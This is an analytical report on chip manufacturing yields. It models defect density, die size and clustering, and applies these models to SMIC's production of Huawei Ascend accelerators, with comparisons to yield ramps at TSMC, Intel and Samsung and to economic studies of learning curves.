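Suppose that dies have one defect each on average. If the defects land independently, 37% of the dies work. Suppose instead that half the wafer has no defects and dies on the other half have two each on average. The overall average is still one defect per die, but yield rises to 57%, because every die in the clean half works, as do 14% of those in the other half. Clustering raises yield because additional defects on a die that has already failed don't reduce the number of working dies.

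The usual correction lets the average number of defects per die vary from place to place, then averages the Poisson yield over that variation. Formulas differ in the pattern of variation they use. Murphy's has a triangular distribution, which runs from zero to twice the overall average and peaks in the middle:

*Y = ((1 − exp(−DA)) ÷ DA)²*

The negative binomial formula uses a gamma distribution, a flexible curve that can be narrow or very spread out:

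*Y = (1 + DA/α)^(−α)*

In both, *Y* is die yield, *A* is die area and *D* is the defect density averaged over all the wafers. The new symbol, *α*, is the cluster parameter. A small *α* means strong clustering, and as *α* becomes very large, the formula approaches Poisson's. Bogdanov and colleagues give a typical range of about 0.3 to 7 and treat clustering as negligible when *α* exceeds 4 or 5. Setting *α* to 1 gives Seeds' formula, 1 ÷ (1 + *DA*).

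A factory that counts the defects on each of its dies can calculate *α* from the mean, *μ*, and variance, *σ²*, of those counts, using *α* = *μ²* ÷ (*σ²* − *μ*). If the mean is 2 and the variance is 4, *α* is 2. Outsiders don't have those counts for SMIC, so they have to choose a value for *α*. The negative binomial is a common choice in cost models. *Chiplet Actuary* (Feng and Ma, 2022) and *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) both use it.

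Each formula in the table is fitted to the same starting point, a 137 mm² die with a 70% yield, and then applied to larger dies.

| Formula | Implied *D* (per cm²) | 400 mm² | 665 mm² | 800 mm² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisson | 0.26 | 35% | 18% | 12% |
| Murphy | 0.27 | 38% | 22% | 17% |
| Negative binomial, *α* = 2 | 0.29 | 41% | 26% | 22% |
| Seeds (*α* = 1) | 0.31 | 44% | 32% | 29% |

All four formulas give the same yield for the phone chip. For the largest die, switching from Poisson to the negative binomial with *α* = 2 nearly doubles the estimate, from 12% to 22%, with no new information about the factory. Across the typical range of *α*, the estimate for an 800 mm² die runs from 15% to 45%. The formulas also imply different defect densities, so a published value of *D* is only safe to use with the formula used to calculate it.

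This version of the negative binomial formula may overstate accelerator yields because it assumes that each cluster of defects is larger than a die. Bogdanov and colleagues caution that chips of around a square inch may well be larger than the clusters. A square inch is 645 mm², slightly less than one of the 910C's dies. A die that spans several clusters has both good and bad patches, so it loses much of the benefit of clustering. If clusters were no bigger than the phone chip, an 800 mm² die would be equivalent to 5.8 independent phone chips that all had to work. Its yield would be 0.7 to the power 5.8, or 12%, which matches the Poisson estimate. For dies of this size, Poisson gives a reasonable low estimate and *α* = 2 a moderately high one.

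### What Huawei gained from smaller dies

The formulas show how much Huawei gained by replacing the 910C's 665 mm² dies with 400 mm² ones in the Ascend 950, which Epoch AI expects to depend much more on SMIC. The next table uses the earlier counts of 80 and 143 dies per wafer and the defect densities implied by the phone chip's 70% yield.

| Per wafer | 910C (two 665 mm² dies) | Ascend 950 (two 400 mm² dies) |
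|---|---|---|
| Packages with no defects | 40 | 71 |
| Packages, Poisson | 7 | 25 |
| Packages, negative binomial, *α* = 2 | 10.5 | 29 |
| H100-equivalents, Poisson | 5.5 | 13 |
| H100-equivalents, negative binomial, *α* = 2 | 8 | 15 |

These are the packages that the good dies could fill, before assembly losses. With no defects, the smaller dies would give Huawei only about 17% more computing power per wafer. They give 2.3 times as much under the Poisson model and 1.8 times as much with *α* = 2. Most of the gain from the redesign therefore comes from yield, and that gain is larger when SMIC's process is worse.

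The comparison assumes the same defect density for both chips, which favors the 950. SMIC makes 950 dies on N+3, which is newer and harder to run than the N+2 process it uses for 910C dies. But under the Poisson model, N+3's defect density would have to reach about 0.58, more than twice the value assumed for N+2, before a 950 wafer filled fewer packages than a 910C wafer. For computing power per wafer, the break-even defect density is about 0.47.

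Splitting an 800 mm² chip into two 400 mm² dies improves yield if the manufacturer tests the dies before joining them. Under the Poisson model, if each 400 mm² die has a 35% chance of working, an untested pair has a 12% chance, the same as a single 800 mm² die. With testing, a defect wastes 400 mm² of silicon instead of 800. At the same defect density, a wafer would give about eight working 800 mm² dies, or 25 good pairs of 400 mm² dies.

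Epoch AI's calculation for Huawei's planned vertical stacking of one logic die on another shows how much this selection matters. It simply multiplies the yields of the two layers. About half of the stacks made from phone dies would work, but only about 1% of those made from 800 mm² dies would, even before any bonding failures.

Splitting a design also uses extra area, because each die needs circuitry to exchange data with its neighbour. Feng and Ma assume this circuitry takes up 10% of the area. If it enlarged each die from 400 mm² to 440 mm², the number of pairs would fall from 25 to about 20. Feng and Ma also find that the savings diminish as a design is split into more dies. For 800 mm² of circuitry on a 5 nm process, going from three dies to five cuts the cost of defects by less than another 10%.

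A passing test result is less reliable when yield is low. Liu and colleagues include test errors in their model, with good dies failing and bad ones passing at the same rate. If the test is right 95% of the time and 60% of dies are good, about 3% of those that pass are bad. If only 20% are good, about 17% of those that pass are bad, because there are more bad dies to misjudge. Some of the cost of a poor process therefore appears only after assembly.

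### Losses that defect density leaves out

A die can be free of defects and still be unusable because its transistors switch too slowly or it draws too much power. Parametric yield is the share of otherwise working chips that meet the speed and power requirements. *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* (Patel, Ahmad and Xie, 2023) describes how a chipmaker can raise this yield by loosening the requirements, which allows more variation between chips. It cites a Qualcomm phone processor, made by Samsung on a process with poor yield, whose performance differed by 10% or more between phones under the same conditions. Parametric yield may be a bigger problem for accelerators, which use more power than phone chips. Epoch AI puts a phone chip's power at perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend accelerator's at hundreds.

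Systematic errors come from the design or the process itself and tend to strike the same feature on every die, or a whole wafer at once. SMIC's multi-patterning is an obvious source because each round of printing has to line up with the one before. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is China's most advanced process node to date* explains that the wiring layers are the most vulnerable. Transistors tend to get gradually worse as printing errors grow, but yield in the wiring can collapse once misalignment exceeds what the design tolerates. Making dies smaller does little to help with systematic errors.

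Equipment can also cause such losses. Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) reports, citing a person familiar with the matter, that engineers on one trial production line had to replace Chinese machines with foreign ones to get reasonable output.

The simplest way to allow for these losses is to multiply the formula by a factor that doesn't depend on area:

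*Y = Yₛ × exp(−DA)*

where *Yₛ* is the share of dies that survive systematic and parametric problems. This changes what a phone chip's yield implies about an accelerator. If *Yₛ* is 85%, about half of the Kirin's 30% loss has nothing to do with random defects, and the implied defect density drops from 0.26 to 0.14. Estimated yields for the larger dies rise to 48% at 400 mm², 33% at 665 mm² and 27% at 800 mm². That is a bigger change than switching to the negative binomial with *α* = 2. It also assumes that accelerators pass the speed and power tests as often as phone chips do, which may be too kind to them.

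### Rescuing partly faulty dies

This section has so far assumed that a single defect makes a die unusable. An accelerator die with a defect is often still usable, because much of its area consists of many copies of the same computing core. The manufacturer can switch off a faulty core and sell the chip with the rest.

A hypothetical 665 mm² die has 25 cores of 20 mm² each and 165 mm² of shared circuitry that must be free of defects. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, each core has a 95% chance of being clean and the shared circuitry has a 65% chance. All 25 cores are clean on 27% of dies, so 18% of dies (27% × 65%) are perfect, as before. Exactly one core is faulty on 36% of dies.

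| Faulty cores allowed | Die yield |
|---|---|
| None | 18% |
| One | 41% |
| Two | 57% |
| Three | 63% |

Disabling one core in 25 reduces the chip's arithmetic speed by 4% and more than doubles the number of dies the factory can sell. Yield in this example can't exceed 65% no matter how many cores the manufacturer disables, because a die with a fault in the shared part can't be sold.

Cores also need working connections. In Liu and colleagues' model, a router links each core to the others, so a broken router can cut off a working core. They scatter faults at random across a simulated die, find the largest group of working cores that are still connected, and count the die as good if that group is big enough. For a die that needs 12 cores, six spare core-and-router modules gave the lowest cost per unit of computing over the chip's life. Adding spare routers as well reduced that cost by a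 further 40%. But part of the benefit comes from chips lasting longer, and the simulation used a 14 nm process, so the result doesn't apply directly to SMIC's yields.

Disabling cores helps only if customers buy the resulting chips. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that some of the Ascend dies SMIC makes for Huawei work with degraded performance, but that customers want few of them, unlike Nvidia's degraded dies (quoted on the industry forum SemiWiki). The report doesn't give the share of such dies. The shortage of accelerators since then may have made buyers more willing to accept them.

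The yield and speed in an estimate have to describe the same chips. If the yield includes dies with disabled cores, the estimate should also use the lower speed of the chips Huawei sells.

### What people have reported about SMIC's yields

Nearly all the public figures come from unnamed sources or from analysts who don't explain their methods. Reuters reported two in November 2024, in an article carried by The Edge Malaysia (2024). Wccftech's *Huawei Ascend 910C chip reportedly achieves yield rates equal to NVIDIA H100* quotes a Financial Times report from February 2025. TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025) includes an estimate from the Japanese securities firm Mizuho. Tom's Hardware repeated Bloomberg's figure for Cambricon, as did TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. The highest figure comes from a user of the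 Chinese social network Weibo, and Sohail relays it with open scepticism in *SMIC's Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range*.

| Who reported it | When | Chip or process | Yield | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues, from hearsay | Sept 2023 | SMIC N+2, no die named | 0.14 defects per cm² | Random defects only |
| Reuters, one source | Nov 2024 | 910C | About 20% | "Fully functional" chips; dies or packages unclear |
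| Reuters, several sources | Nov 2024 | 910B | About 50% | Same |
| Financial Times, two sources | Feb 2025 | Huawei's latest AI chips | Close to 40% | "Functional" chips; dies or packages unclear |
| CSIS, one source | March 2025 | 666 mm² Ascend die | About 20% | Fully functional dies |
| Mizuho | May 2025 | 910C | About 30% | Not stated |
| Morgan Stanley, a forecast | 2025 | SMIC's AI chips, mainly Ascend | 30% by the end of 2025 | Usable chips per wafer |
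| Bloomberg | Late 2025 | Cambricon Siyuan 590 and 690 | About 20% | Usable chips, apparently dies |
| Weibo user | 2025 | SMIC "5 nm", no die named | 60–70% | Not stated |

The definition in the Reuters rows comes from Design & Reuse's summary of the story. The two Reuters figures are hard to reconcile. TechNode describes the 910C as two 910B chips joined together, so both products should have much the same die yield. Huawei may accept weaker dies for the 910B, or the 20% may refer to finished 910Cs. Two dies with a 50% yield would both work 25% of the time, and CSIS's sources thought about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, according to Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Multiplying the two gives about 19%. But this calculation assumes that Huawei joins dies without testing them first, which it has good reason to avoid, so the match may be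 a coincidence.

CSIS's figure of about 16 fully functional dies out of 80 is the most useful because CSIS specifies the die, its size and the standard for counting it as good. But the figure rests on one source, and it seems to contradict the Financial Times, which had reported a yield twice as high weeks before. The difference between "functional" and "fully functional" could explain the gap, since accepting dies with a single disabled core had about the same effect in the invented example above. But the Financial Times also put yield at 20% about a year earlier, so CSIS's source may have been out of date. Judging whether yields at a new process can double that quickly requires looking at past production ramps.

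TSMC made many of the 910C's dies, so a yield measured on finished packages could partly reflect TSMC's work. Tsai and Li, however, attribute the 40% yield to SMIC's N+2 process in *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. They also say that this yield made the Ascend line profitable for the first time and that Huawei was aiming for 60%. Reuters had put the threshold for commercial viability above 70%. A company whose customers have few alternatives can presumably make money at a lower yield than one selling phone chips in a crowded market.

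Converting the yields to defect densities removes some of the apparent disagreement. Under the Poisson model, a 20% yield on a 665 mm² die implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, 30% implies 0.18 and 40% implies 0.14. Patel and colleagues heard the same 0.14 figure in 2023, when they argued that SMIC's yields were good and called a rumoured 10% nonsense. It is also close to the 0.13 that Feng and Ma assumed for early 7 nm production. So the optimistic claim about SMIC's process and the seemingly poor 40% yield for Huawei's accelerators describe about the same performance.

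The claimed defect density of 0.14 per cm² is harder to reconcile with the 20% yield that Reuters and CSIS heard later. Either the 0.14 figure, which is hearsay, was too low, or about half of the dies that escaped random defects failed for other reasons. Patel and colleagues called parametric yield the more important unknown. They also illustrated SMIC's potential with a 50% yield on dies the size of Nvidia's H100, roughly 800 mm², but their defect density gives only 33% for such a die under Poisson, or 41% with *α* = 2. In the September 2025 report on Huawei's production, Patel and colleagues called SMIC's 7 nm yields poor and attributed this partly to the large size of Ascend dies.

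The 60–70% yield claimed on Weibo would be less remarkable if it referred to a phone chip. The user compared it with the yield of a Samsung process used for a phone processor, which suggests that it did. Under the Poisson model, a yield of 60–70% on a 137 mm² die implies 23–35% for the Ascend 950's 400 mm² dies and 8–18% for a 665 mm² die. The claim is weak evidence in any case, and a rival tipster's source in China dismissed it as invented.

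Cambricon's 20% yield can't be converted in the same way, because the reports don't give the area of its dies. Tom's Hardware notes that the failures could include dies that miss their speed or voltage targets, and that Cambricon might sell some of these as lesser products. If so, it can sell more chips per wafer than the 20% suggests. Tom's Hardware and TechRadar both compare the figure with TSMC's newest 2 nm process, which Tom's Hardware says yielded more than 60% in test runs. Without die sizes, that comparison shows very little about which factory has the lower defect density.

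A fair estimate of the yield for 910C dies made in 2025 is 20–40%, with the 30% from Mizuho and Morgan Stanley's forecast in the middle of that range. The lower figure suits a strict standard for usable dies, and the higher one a standard that accepts some disabled cores.

None of these figures is for the 400 mm² die that Huawei now depends on. If N+3 had the same defect density as N+2, a yield of 20–40% at 665 mm² would become 38–58% at 400 mm² under the Poisson formula, or 33–55% with clustering (*α* = 2). Clustering lowers the estimate here because the calculation goes from a larger die to a smaller one. At yields of 33–58%, a wafer would give about 24 to 41 pairs of good dies.

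N+3 is probably worse than that, at least at first. SemiAnalysis took apart a phone processor made on N+3 and concluded that SMIC is relying more heavily on multi-patterning and that each step forward adds cost and process risk. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), published in March, TechInsights accepted that N+3 could make good phone chips, but expected low yields on much larger data-centre dies and did not consider the process viable for them. By then Huawei already had the 950PR in mass production. TechInsights was more hopeful about smaller dies in May, which is compatible with its earlier judgement, since a density of 0.4 defects per cm² would give a yield of 20% at 400 mm² but only 4% at 800 mm².

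## How fast yields have improved in past production ramps

The Financial Times put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at about 20% in early 2024 and close to 40% a year later. How fast engineers can remove defects determines whether yield can double that quickly and what SMIC's newer N+3 process might reach by 2027. Chipmakers call the rise in yield after a process begins production a yield ramp. Most public numbers on ramps come from TSMC, the most successful foundry, so a forecast for SMIC should also consider companies that struggled.

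### Learning by time or by output

The simpler model makes defect density fall with time:

*D(t) = D∞ + (D₀ − D∞) × exp(−t/τ)*

Here *t* is the number of months since production began, *D₀* is the starting defect density, *D∞* is the floor it approaches, and *τ* is the number of months it takes to close 63% of the gap between them. Suppose a process starts at 0.5 defects per square centimetre, with a floor of 0.1 and a *τ* of six months. Its defect density falls to 0.25 after six months, 0.15 after a year and 0.11 after two years. Under the Poisson formula, yield on a 400 mm² die rises from 14% to 37%, then 54%, then 65%. The defect floor limits yield to 67%.

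Economists usually prefer a learning curve, in which unit cost falls as experience accumulates:

*C(Q) = C₁ × Q^(−b)*

*Q* is cumulative output, *C₁* is the cost of the first unit and *b* sets the slope. Every doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). A learning rate of 20% corresponds to a *b* of about 0.32.

The time formula assumes that engineers solve problems at a pace that doesn't depend on how many wafers they run, until the tools or design prevent further improvement. The learning curve assumes that experience comes from production itself, and that each doubling of cumulative output helps as much as the one before, without limit.

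If output grows by a constant percentage each month, a cost decline driven by cumulative output is hard to distinguish from one driven by time, because cumulative output doubles at regular intervals. The two differ when output is flat, because each doubling then takes longer than the last. A factory running 20,000 wafers a month needs two weeks to go from 10,000 cumulative wafers to 20,000, but 16 months to go from 320,000 to 640,000.

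The learning curve and the time formula differ even more when sanctions hold output down. If export controls keep a factory at a quarter of the volume it would otherwise have run, its cumulative output is two doublings behind at every date. With a 20% learning rate, the learning curve then predicts a unit cost 56% higher than it would have been without the controls, while the time formula predicts no difference.

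Real factories probably fall somewhere between the two. Ha's *Compound Learning Curve Model for Semiconductor Manufacturing* combines a learning curve with a growth curve and tests the combined model on historical data for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers.

### TSMC's ramps

In December 2019, TSMC presented a test chip from its 5 nm process, which was then in risk production, the small runs before volume manufacturing. The average yield was about 80%, and the best wafers exceeded 90%. Cutress (2019), in *Early TSMC 5nm Test Chip Yields 80%, HVM Coming in H1 2020*, inferred that the chip's area was only 17.92 mm² from the size of its memory, which TSMC said took up 30% of the chip. An 80% yield on a die that small implies about 1.27 defects per square centimetre. At that density, Murphy's formula, which matches Cutress's numbers, gives a yield of 32% for a 100 mm² phone processor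 and about 4% for a 400 mm² accelerator die.

*'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'* (Cutress, 2020) reports that by August 2020, TSMC put the defect density of the same process at 0.10 to 0.11 and expected it to fall below 0.10 in the next quarter. Taken literally, the two figures mean that defect density fell twelvefold in about eight months, which gives a *τ* of around three months. That is too fast to use as a benchmark. TSMC never published the 1.27 figure, and the test chip had no repair circuits, so it counted memory faults that a commercial chip might have survived. The measurements may also have been some months old when TSMC presented them.

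TSMC's defect density for its 7 nm process is more useful for comparison with SMIC because TSMC reached it with DUV machines, the same general type that SMIC has to use. Three quarters after volume production began, the process had 0.09 defects per square centimetre. At that density, the Poisson yield is 70% for a 400 mm² die and 55% for a 665 mm² die, the size used in Huawei's 910C.

In April 2025, TSMC showed a chart of defect density for four process generations, from three quarters before mass production to six quarters after. The chart has no absolute values, so it shows only how the defect density of TSMC's 2 nm process, N2, compared with that of earlier processes at the same stage. The version in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC discloses N2 defect density* was redrawn by AI, so its curves are not worth measuring. The article also describes the chart inconsistently, reporting that N2 had fewer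 defects than all its predecessors two quarters before mass production, but also that its defect density started above that of 5 nm and roughly followed that of 3 nm.

The article reports that defects fell fastest early on at 5 nm and more gradually at 7 nm. Cutress suggests that EUV may partly explain why 5 nm did better, since one EUV step replaces about four DUV steps and each step can reduce yield. TSMC credits production volume and the variety of products on a process, both of which help engineers find problems sooner. TSMC's explanation supports using a learning curve rather than a formula based on time alone.

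TSMC's 2026 updates add little. *Dr. Cliff Hou and the TSMC N2 Process Technology* (Nenni, 2026), a summary of a TSMC presentation, reports that N2 is in volume production with an "improved yield learning curve" but gives no defect densities. First-year output at 2 nm should be 45% higher than at 3 nm, which would speed learning if volume matters as much as TSMC thinks.

Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* reports that yield on a 256-megabit test memory block rose from over 80% to nearly 90% in about three months on A14, a process due in 2028. On N2, yield on the same kind of block rose from over 50% in April 2023 to over 80% a year later. These blocks are small and repetitive, so their yields are much higher than those of real products. But if the block stays the same size, its area cancels out of the Poisson formula, and the change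 in yield gives the relative change in defect density. On N2, defect density fell by about two thirds in a year. On A14, it roughly halved in three months, although the reported yields are too vague to give a precise figure.

Huawei's reported improvement is modest by comparison. For yield on a 665 mm² die to rise from 20% to 40% in a year, defect density has to fall by 43%, from 0.24 to 0.14. A drop of that size doubles the yield because the die is so large. The modest improvement required makes the Financial Times figures plausible, and makes it more likely that CSIS's 20% was out of date.

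### Ramps that went badly

Intel's 18A process has had a rougher start than TSMC's recent ones, even though Intel can buy EUV machines. 18A introduced a new kind of transistor and a new way of delivering power to the chip at the same time. TechSpot reported in August 2025 that some insiders thought Intel had taken on too much risk in one step. Intel's chief financial officer, David Zinsner, later acknowledged much the same, according to TechNews' *英特爾承認太快推 Intel 18A 超出能力範圍，但 Intel 14A 因此得益進度順利* (2026). Intel then changed its approach, stabilising the chips' performance first and working on yield month by month.

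It is still unclear how bad the yields were. In September 2024, Intel said 18A had fewer than 0.4 defects per square centimetre. HotHardware's *Intel's Alleged 18A Chip Manufacturing Struggles* calculates that this would give a yield of about 64% on a 115 mm² die, the estimated size of the largest die in Panther Lake, Intel's first 18A processor. But the aggregator Particle News summarised reports in 2025 that only 5–10% of Panther Lake chips were usable, compared with the 50% or more that Intel has historically needed for profitable production. Zinsner disputed the single-digit figures, and Intel declined to give its own.

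The figures from 2026 don't agree either. In July, TechSpot relayed a note from BlueFin Research Partners suggesting that 18A was near the lower end of a range of 0.1 to 0.2 defects per square centimetre. The same month, TechNews' *AMD 也下單？* (2026) relayed market talk of an 85% yield. In November, Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said yield was "now at 70%" but, as Rojas points out in *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process* (2026), didn't specify which measure of yield he meant. The table uses the Poisson formula to convert the yields to defect densities, assuming they all refer to a 115 mm² die.

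| When | Reported for 18A | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Intel's own statement | Below 0.4 |
| 2025 | 5–10% yield, disputed by Intel | 2.0–2.6 |
| July 2026 | BlueFin's note | Near 0.1 |
| July 2026 | 85% yield, market talk | 0.14 |
| November 2026 | 70% yield, Tan | 0.31 |

If the 2025 reports were roughly right, most of the failures can't have been random defects of the kind Intel counted in 2024. Chips that missed their speed or power targets could explain the gap. Tan's 70% is compatible with BlueFin's range only if he meant a larger die, roughly 180 to 360 mm². Intel is a listed American company that talks to analysts every quarter, and outsiders still can't place its defect density within a factor of three, so the disagreements over SMIC are unsurprising.

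Intel's John Pitzer said in November 2025 that yield on a new ramp improves by an industry average of about 7% a month, and that Panther Lake was now on that path after "sort of erratic" progress (quoted in Overclock3D's *Intel confirms steady 18A yield improvements and 14A progress*). He didn't say whether he meant 7% of the current yield or 7 percentage points. Starting from 30%, yield would reach 68% after a year of relative gains, which would fit Tan's later figure quite well, or 100% after ten months of 7-point gains. Neither rate can hold for long, so a forecast for SMIC that used either one would need a ceiling.

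Samsung's 3 nm process was also slow to ramp. It went into production in 2022, again with a new kind of transistor, and Samsung struggled with its yields for years. The available yield figures come mostly from press reports, so they are too unreliable to estimate *τ*. But Samsung had EUV machines and decades of experience, and these did not guarantee a fast ramp.

Yields can improve at different rates even within one company. Intel's chief financial officer says defect density on 14A, the company's next process, is falling faster than on any Intel process since 22 nm (Tom's Hardware, *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected*). SMIC's yields on N+3 may therefore not improve at the rate they did on N+2.

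### What economists have measured

*Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) is the most cited study of learning in chipmaking. It uses quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on seven generations of DRAM, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips, made by 32 firms. The data cover prices and each firm's shipments but not costs, which companies keep secret. Irwin and Klenow therefore infer costs from a model of competition in which a firm's profit margin depends on its market share and on how strongly buyers respond to price.

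They find an average learning rate of 20%, with estimates for individual chips from 10% to 27%. The industry's customary figure was 28%, but they trace it to simple comparisons of average price and total output in the 1960s and early 1970s.

They also estimate how much firms learn from one another. A chip made by a rival adds about 0.3 as much to a firm's experience as a chip it makes itself, and the rival's nationality makes no clear difference. In rounded form,

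*Experience = own cumulative output + 0.3 × everyone else's*

Suppose a company has made 1 million chips and its rivals have made 10 million. Its experience is equivalent to having made 4 million chips itself. If it couldn't learn from its rivals, its experience would be only 1 million chips, two doublings less, and its unit cost would be 56% higher.

The isolated company would then appear to learn faster. If it doubles its own output, its experience doubles and its cost falls by 20%. When the connected company doubles its output from 1 million to 2 million, its experience rises only from 4 million to 5 million, and its cost falls by about 7%. A company cut off from the rest of the industry can therefore improve rapidly just because it started far behind.

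Irwin and Klenow can't tell how knowledge moves between firms. It might move through joint ventures, engineers changing jobs or informal conversations. They also lack data on research spending after production begins, so some of what they attribute to output may come from research. They find that experience with one generation of DRAM did little to cut the cost of the next. If that applied to SMIC, the company would have to relearn a good deal on N+3.

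In *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024 working paper, revised February 2026), Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues study foundries, which are closer to SMIC's business than DRAM makers are. They use confidential industry data from 2004 to 2019 and, like Irwin and Klenow, infer costs from a model. They estimate a learning rate of about 22%. Unlike Irwin and Klenow, they find that experience with one technology helps a foundry with others, a more favorable result for N+3.

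Goldberg and colleagues also find large spillovers across borders. When they leave these out of the model, learning appears much slower. They suspect the knowledge travels through equipment suppliers, chip designers who use several foundries, licensing, and engineers hired from abroad. All of these depend on decisions that companies and governments can reverse. They found no country other than the United States that built a chip industry without substantial foreign technology, and they think this explains why China, with policies much like those of South Korea and Taiwan, has struggled to reach the frontier.

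Unlike these two studies, Chung (2001) observes yield directly in *The learning curve and the yield factor*. He measures learning by the share of sellable chips on each wafer, which he tracks for each Korean firm through successive generations of memory chips. This avoids inferring costs from prices, which also fall when new competitors reduce margins. However, manufacturers can replace faulty rows of cells in memory chips with spares, so memory yields can rise faster than those of logic dies at the same defect density.

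Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, find that yields improve because engineers deliberately work to improve them, not as a by-product of running more wafers. Higher volume still helps because it provides more data and money. But a factory that doubles its output without enough engineers to study the failures is unlikely to get the usual yield gain.

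They also find that companies lose knowledge when they move a process from the development line to the factory, but lose less when the two sites are close together and have the same equipment. A new process also slows learning on older ones because it takes engineers away from them.

### Turning a learning rate into a yield

Analysts sometimes apply an economist's learning rate to yield. If a wafer costs the same to process however many of its dies work, the cost per good die is inversely proportional to yield. A 20% fall in cost then requires yield to rise by a factor of 1.25 (1 ÷ 0.8). The table starts from a 20% yield and also gives the defect density at each yield, calculated with the Poisson formula for a 665 mm² die.

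| Doublings of output | Yield | Defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.24 |
| 1 | 25% | 0.21 |
| 2 | 31% | 0.17 |
| 3 | 39% | 0.14 |
| 4 | 49% | 0.11 |
| 5 | 61% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 76% | 0.04 |
| 7 | 95% | 0.01 |
| 8 | 119% | Impossible |

The rule gives a yield of about 76% after six doublings and an impossible yield of more than 100% after eight. It becomes implausible well before yield reaches 100%, because by the fifth doubling it requires fewer defects than TSMC reported for 7 nm, and by the sixth, less than half as many. For dies of this size, the rule is a reasonable approximation for perhaps four doublings.

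Each doubling also takes longer than the last. Starting from 10,000 cumulative wafers, six doublings require another 630,000 wafers. A line running 20,000 wafers a month would need about two and a half years to process them, and a line running 5,000 a month would need more than ten years.

In practice the cost of processing a wafer also changes. Engineers can speed up machines, remove steps, use fewer chemicals and negotiate cheaper supplies, and a busier factory spreads the price of its equipment over more wafers. Intel cut the manufacturing cost of its main Panther Lake model by about 50% in the first part of 2026 and expected to cut another 20% by the end of the year, according to IT之家's *英特尔：Intel 18A产能显著增长，良率持续高于预期* (2026). If higher yield alone explained these savings, yield would have had to double by July and reach two and a half times its starting level by December. That could have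 happened, since yield started so low, but Intel was also expanding output quickly, which cuts the cost per wafer. Hsiao noted in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* (October 2026) that the savings were reaching individual products and the foundry business at different speeds.

Yield used to matter more to chip costs. Irwin and Klenow cite an OECD estimate that yield losses accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making a 64-kilobit DRAM in 1982, and they note that up to 90% of output could be scrap early in a chip's life. When yield is that low, improving it is by far the best way to cut costs. As yield rises, maintaining a given learning rate depends increasingly on other ways of cutting costs.

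A 20% learning rate for cost is an upper limit on yield's contribution if wafer costs are also falling. It could understate that contribution if wafers are becoming more expensive, as they may be at SMIC when a new process adds patterning steps. It is safer to estimate supply by modeling defect density and converting it to yield for the die in question, without using cost.

### What carries over to SMIC

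SMIC was making phone processors in volume on its N+2 process by September 2023. About 18 months later, reported yields for Huawei's accelerators implied between 0.14 and 0.24 defects per square centimetre, or 1.5 to 2.7 times what TSMC reported for 7 nm after nine months. Some of that gap may come from dies rejected for being too slow or using too much power, but the gap is large enough to suggest that SMIC's yields improve more slowly than TSMC's did.

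The lack of EUV, which is the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. Cutress estimates that TSMC's 7 nm process used 90 to 95 masks, the patterned plates used to print each layer, and that 5 nm needed 75 to 80 with EUV but might have needed 110 or more without it. SMIC's N+3 probably needs fewer than 110, because its density of about 113 million transistors per square millimetre is closer to that of TSMC's 7 nm (96 million) than its 5 nm (177 million). Even with 110 masks, if each added the same number of defects, TSMC's 7 nm defect density would rise only from 0.09 to about 0.11 per cm², and yield on a 400 mm² die would fall from 70% to 65%. Multi-patterning can reduce yield further if successive layers don't line up, but TSMC's 7 nm process shows that a chipmaker can reach a low defect density with DUV alone.

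TSMC did so with machines and spare parts it could order freely, and with help from the companies that made them. SMIC is replacing some of its foreign machines with Chinese ones, and Hatch and Mowery's findings suggest that this hurts because knowledge gained on one set of equipment doesn't fully transfer to another. The change could raise *D∞* if the Chinese machines are less precise, and it will probably lengthen *τ* regardless, because engineers have to learn the machines and the process at the same time. Intel's trouble with 18A also came from making several changes at once.

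SMIC also has fewer people to learn from. Goldberg and colleagues think knowledge crosses borders partly through hiring engineers abroad and working closely with foreign suppliers, and US controls restrict both. In Irwin and Klenow's formula, this makes the weight on other firms' production smaller than 0.3 for SMIC. But SMIC keeps what it learned before the controls, and it can still learn some things from published papers and dismantled chips.

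SMIC's long production cycle slows learning too. At JP Morgan's estimate of six months per wafer, SMIC needs 18 months to complete as many cycles as TSMC could in its first nine months of 7 nm production. Engineers can test individual steps without waiting for a finished wafer, so *τ* won't necessarily double. But SMIC is late to discover faults that appear only in the finished die.

Despite sanctions, SMIC may have as much production to learn from as Intel does. Intel made about 30,000 wafers a month on 18A in mid-2026, according to BlueFin, while estimates of China's advanced output that year range from under 20,000 to 60,000. SMIC also has a variety of designs to learn from, since Liang and Li count 15 chip designers seeking space on its 7 nm-class lines.

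Guaranteed demand helps SMIC more than anything else. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, describes Chinese AI companies as a captive market, since sanctions leave them few other suppliers. Ma reports that SMIC earned 90.8% of its third-quarter revenue in China, and it has raised prices while its factories run nearly full. Unlike Intel, which had to win over outside customers who could choose TSMC, SMIC can keep selling chips from a poor process until it fixes the process. Huawei was apparently making money on its accelerators at a 40% yield.

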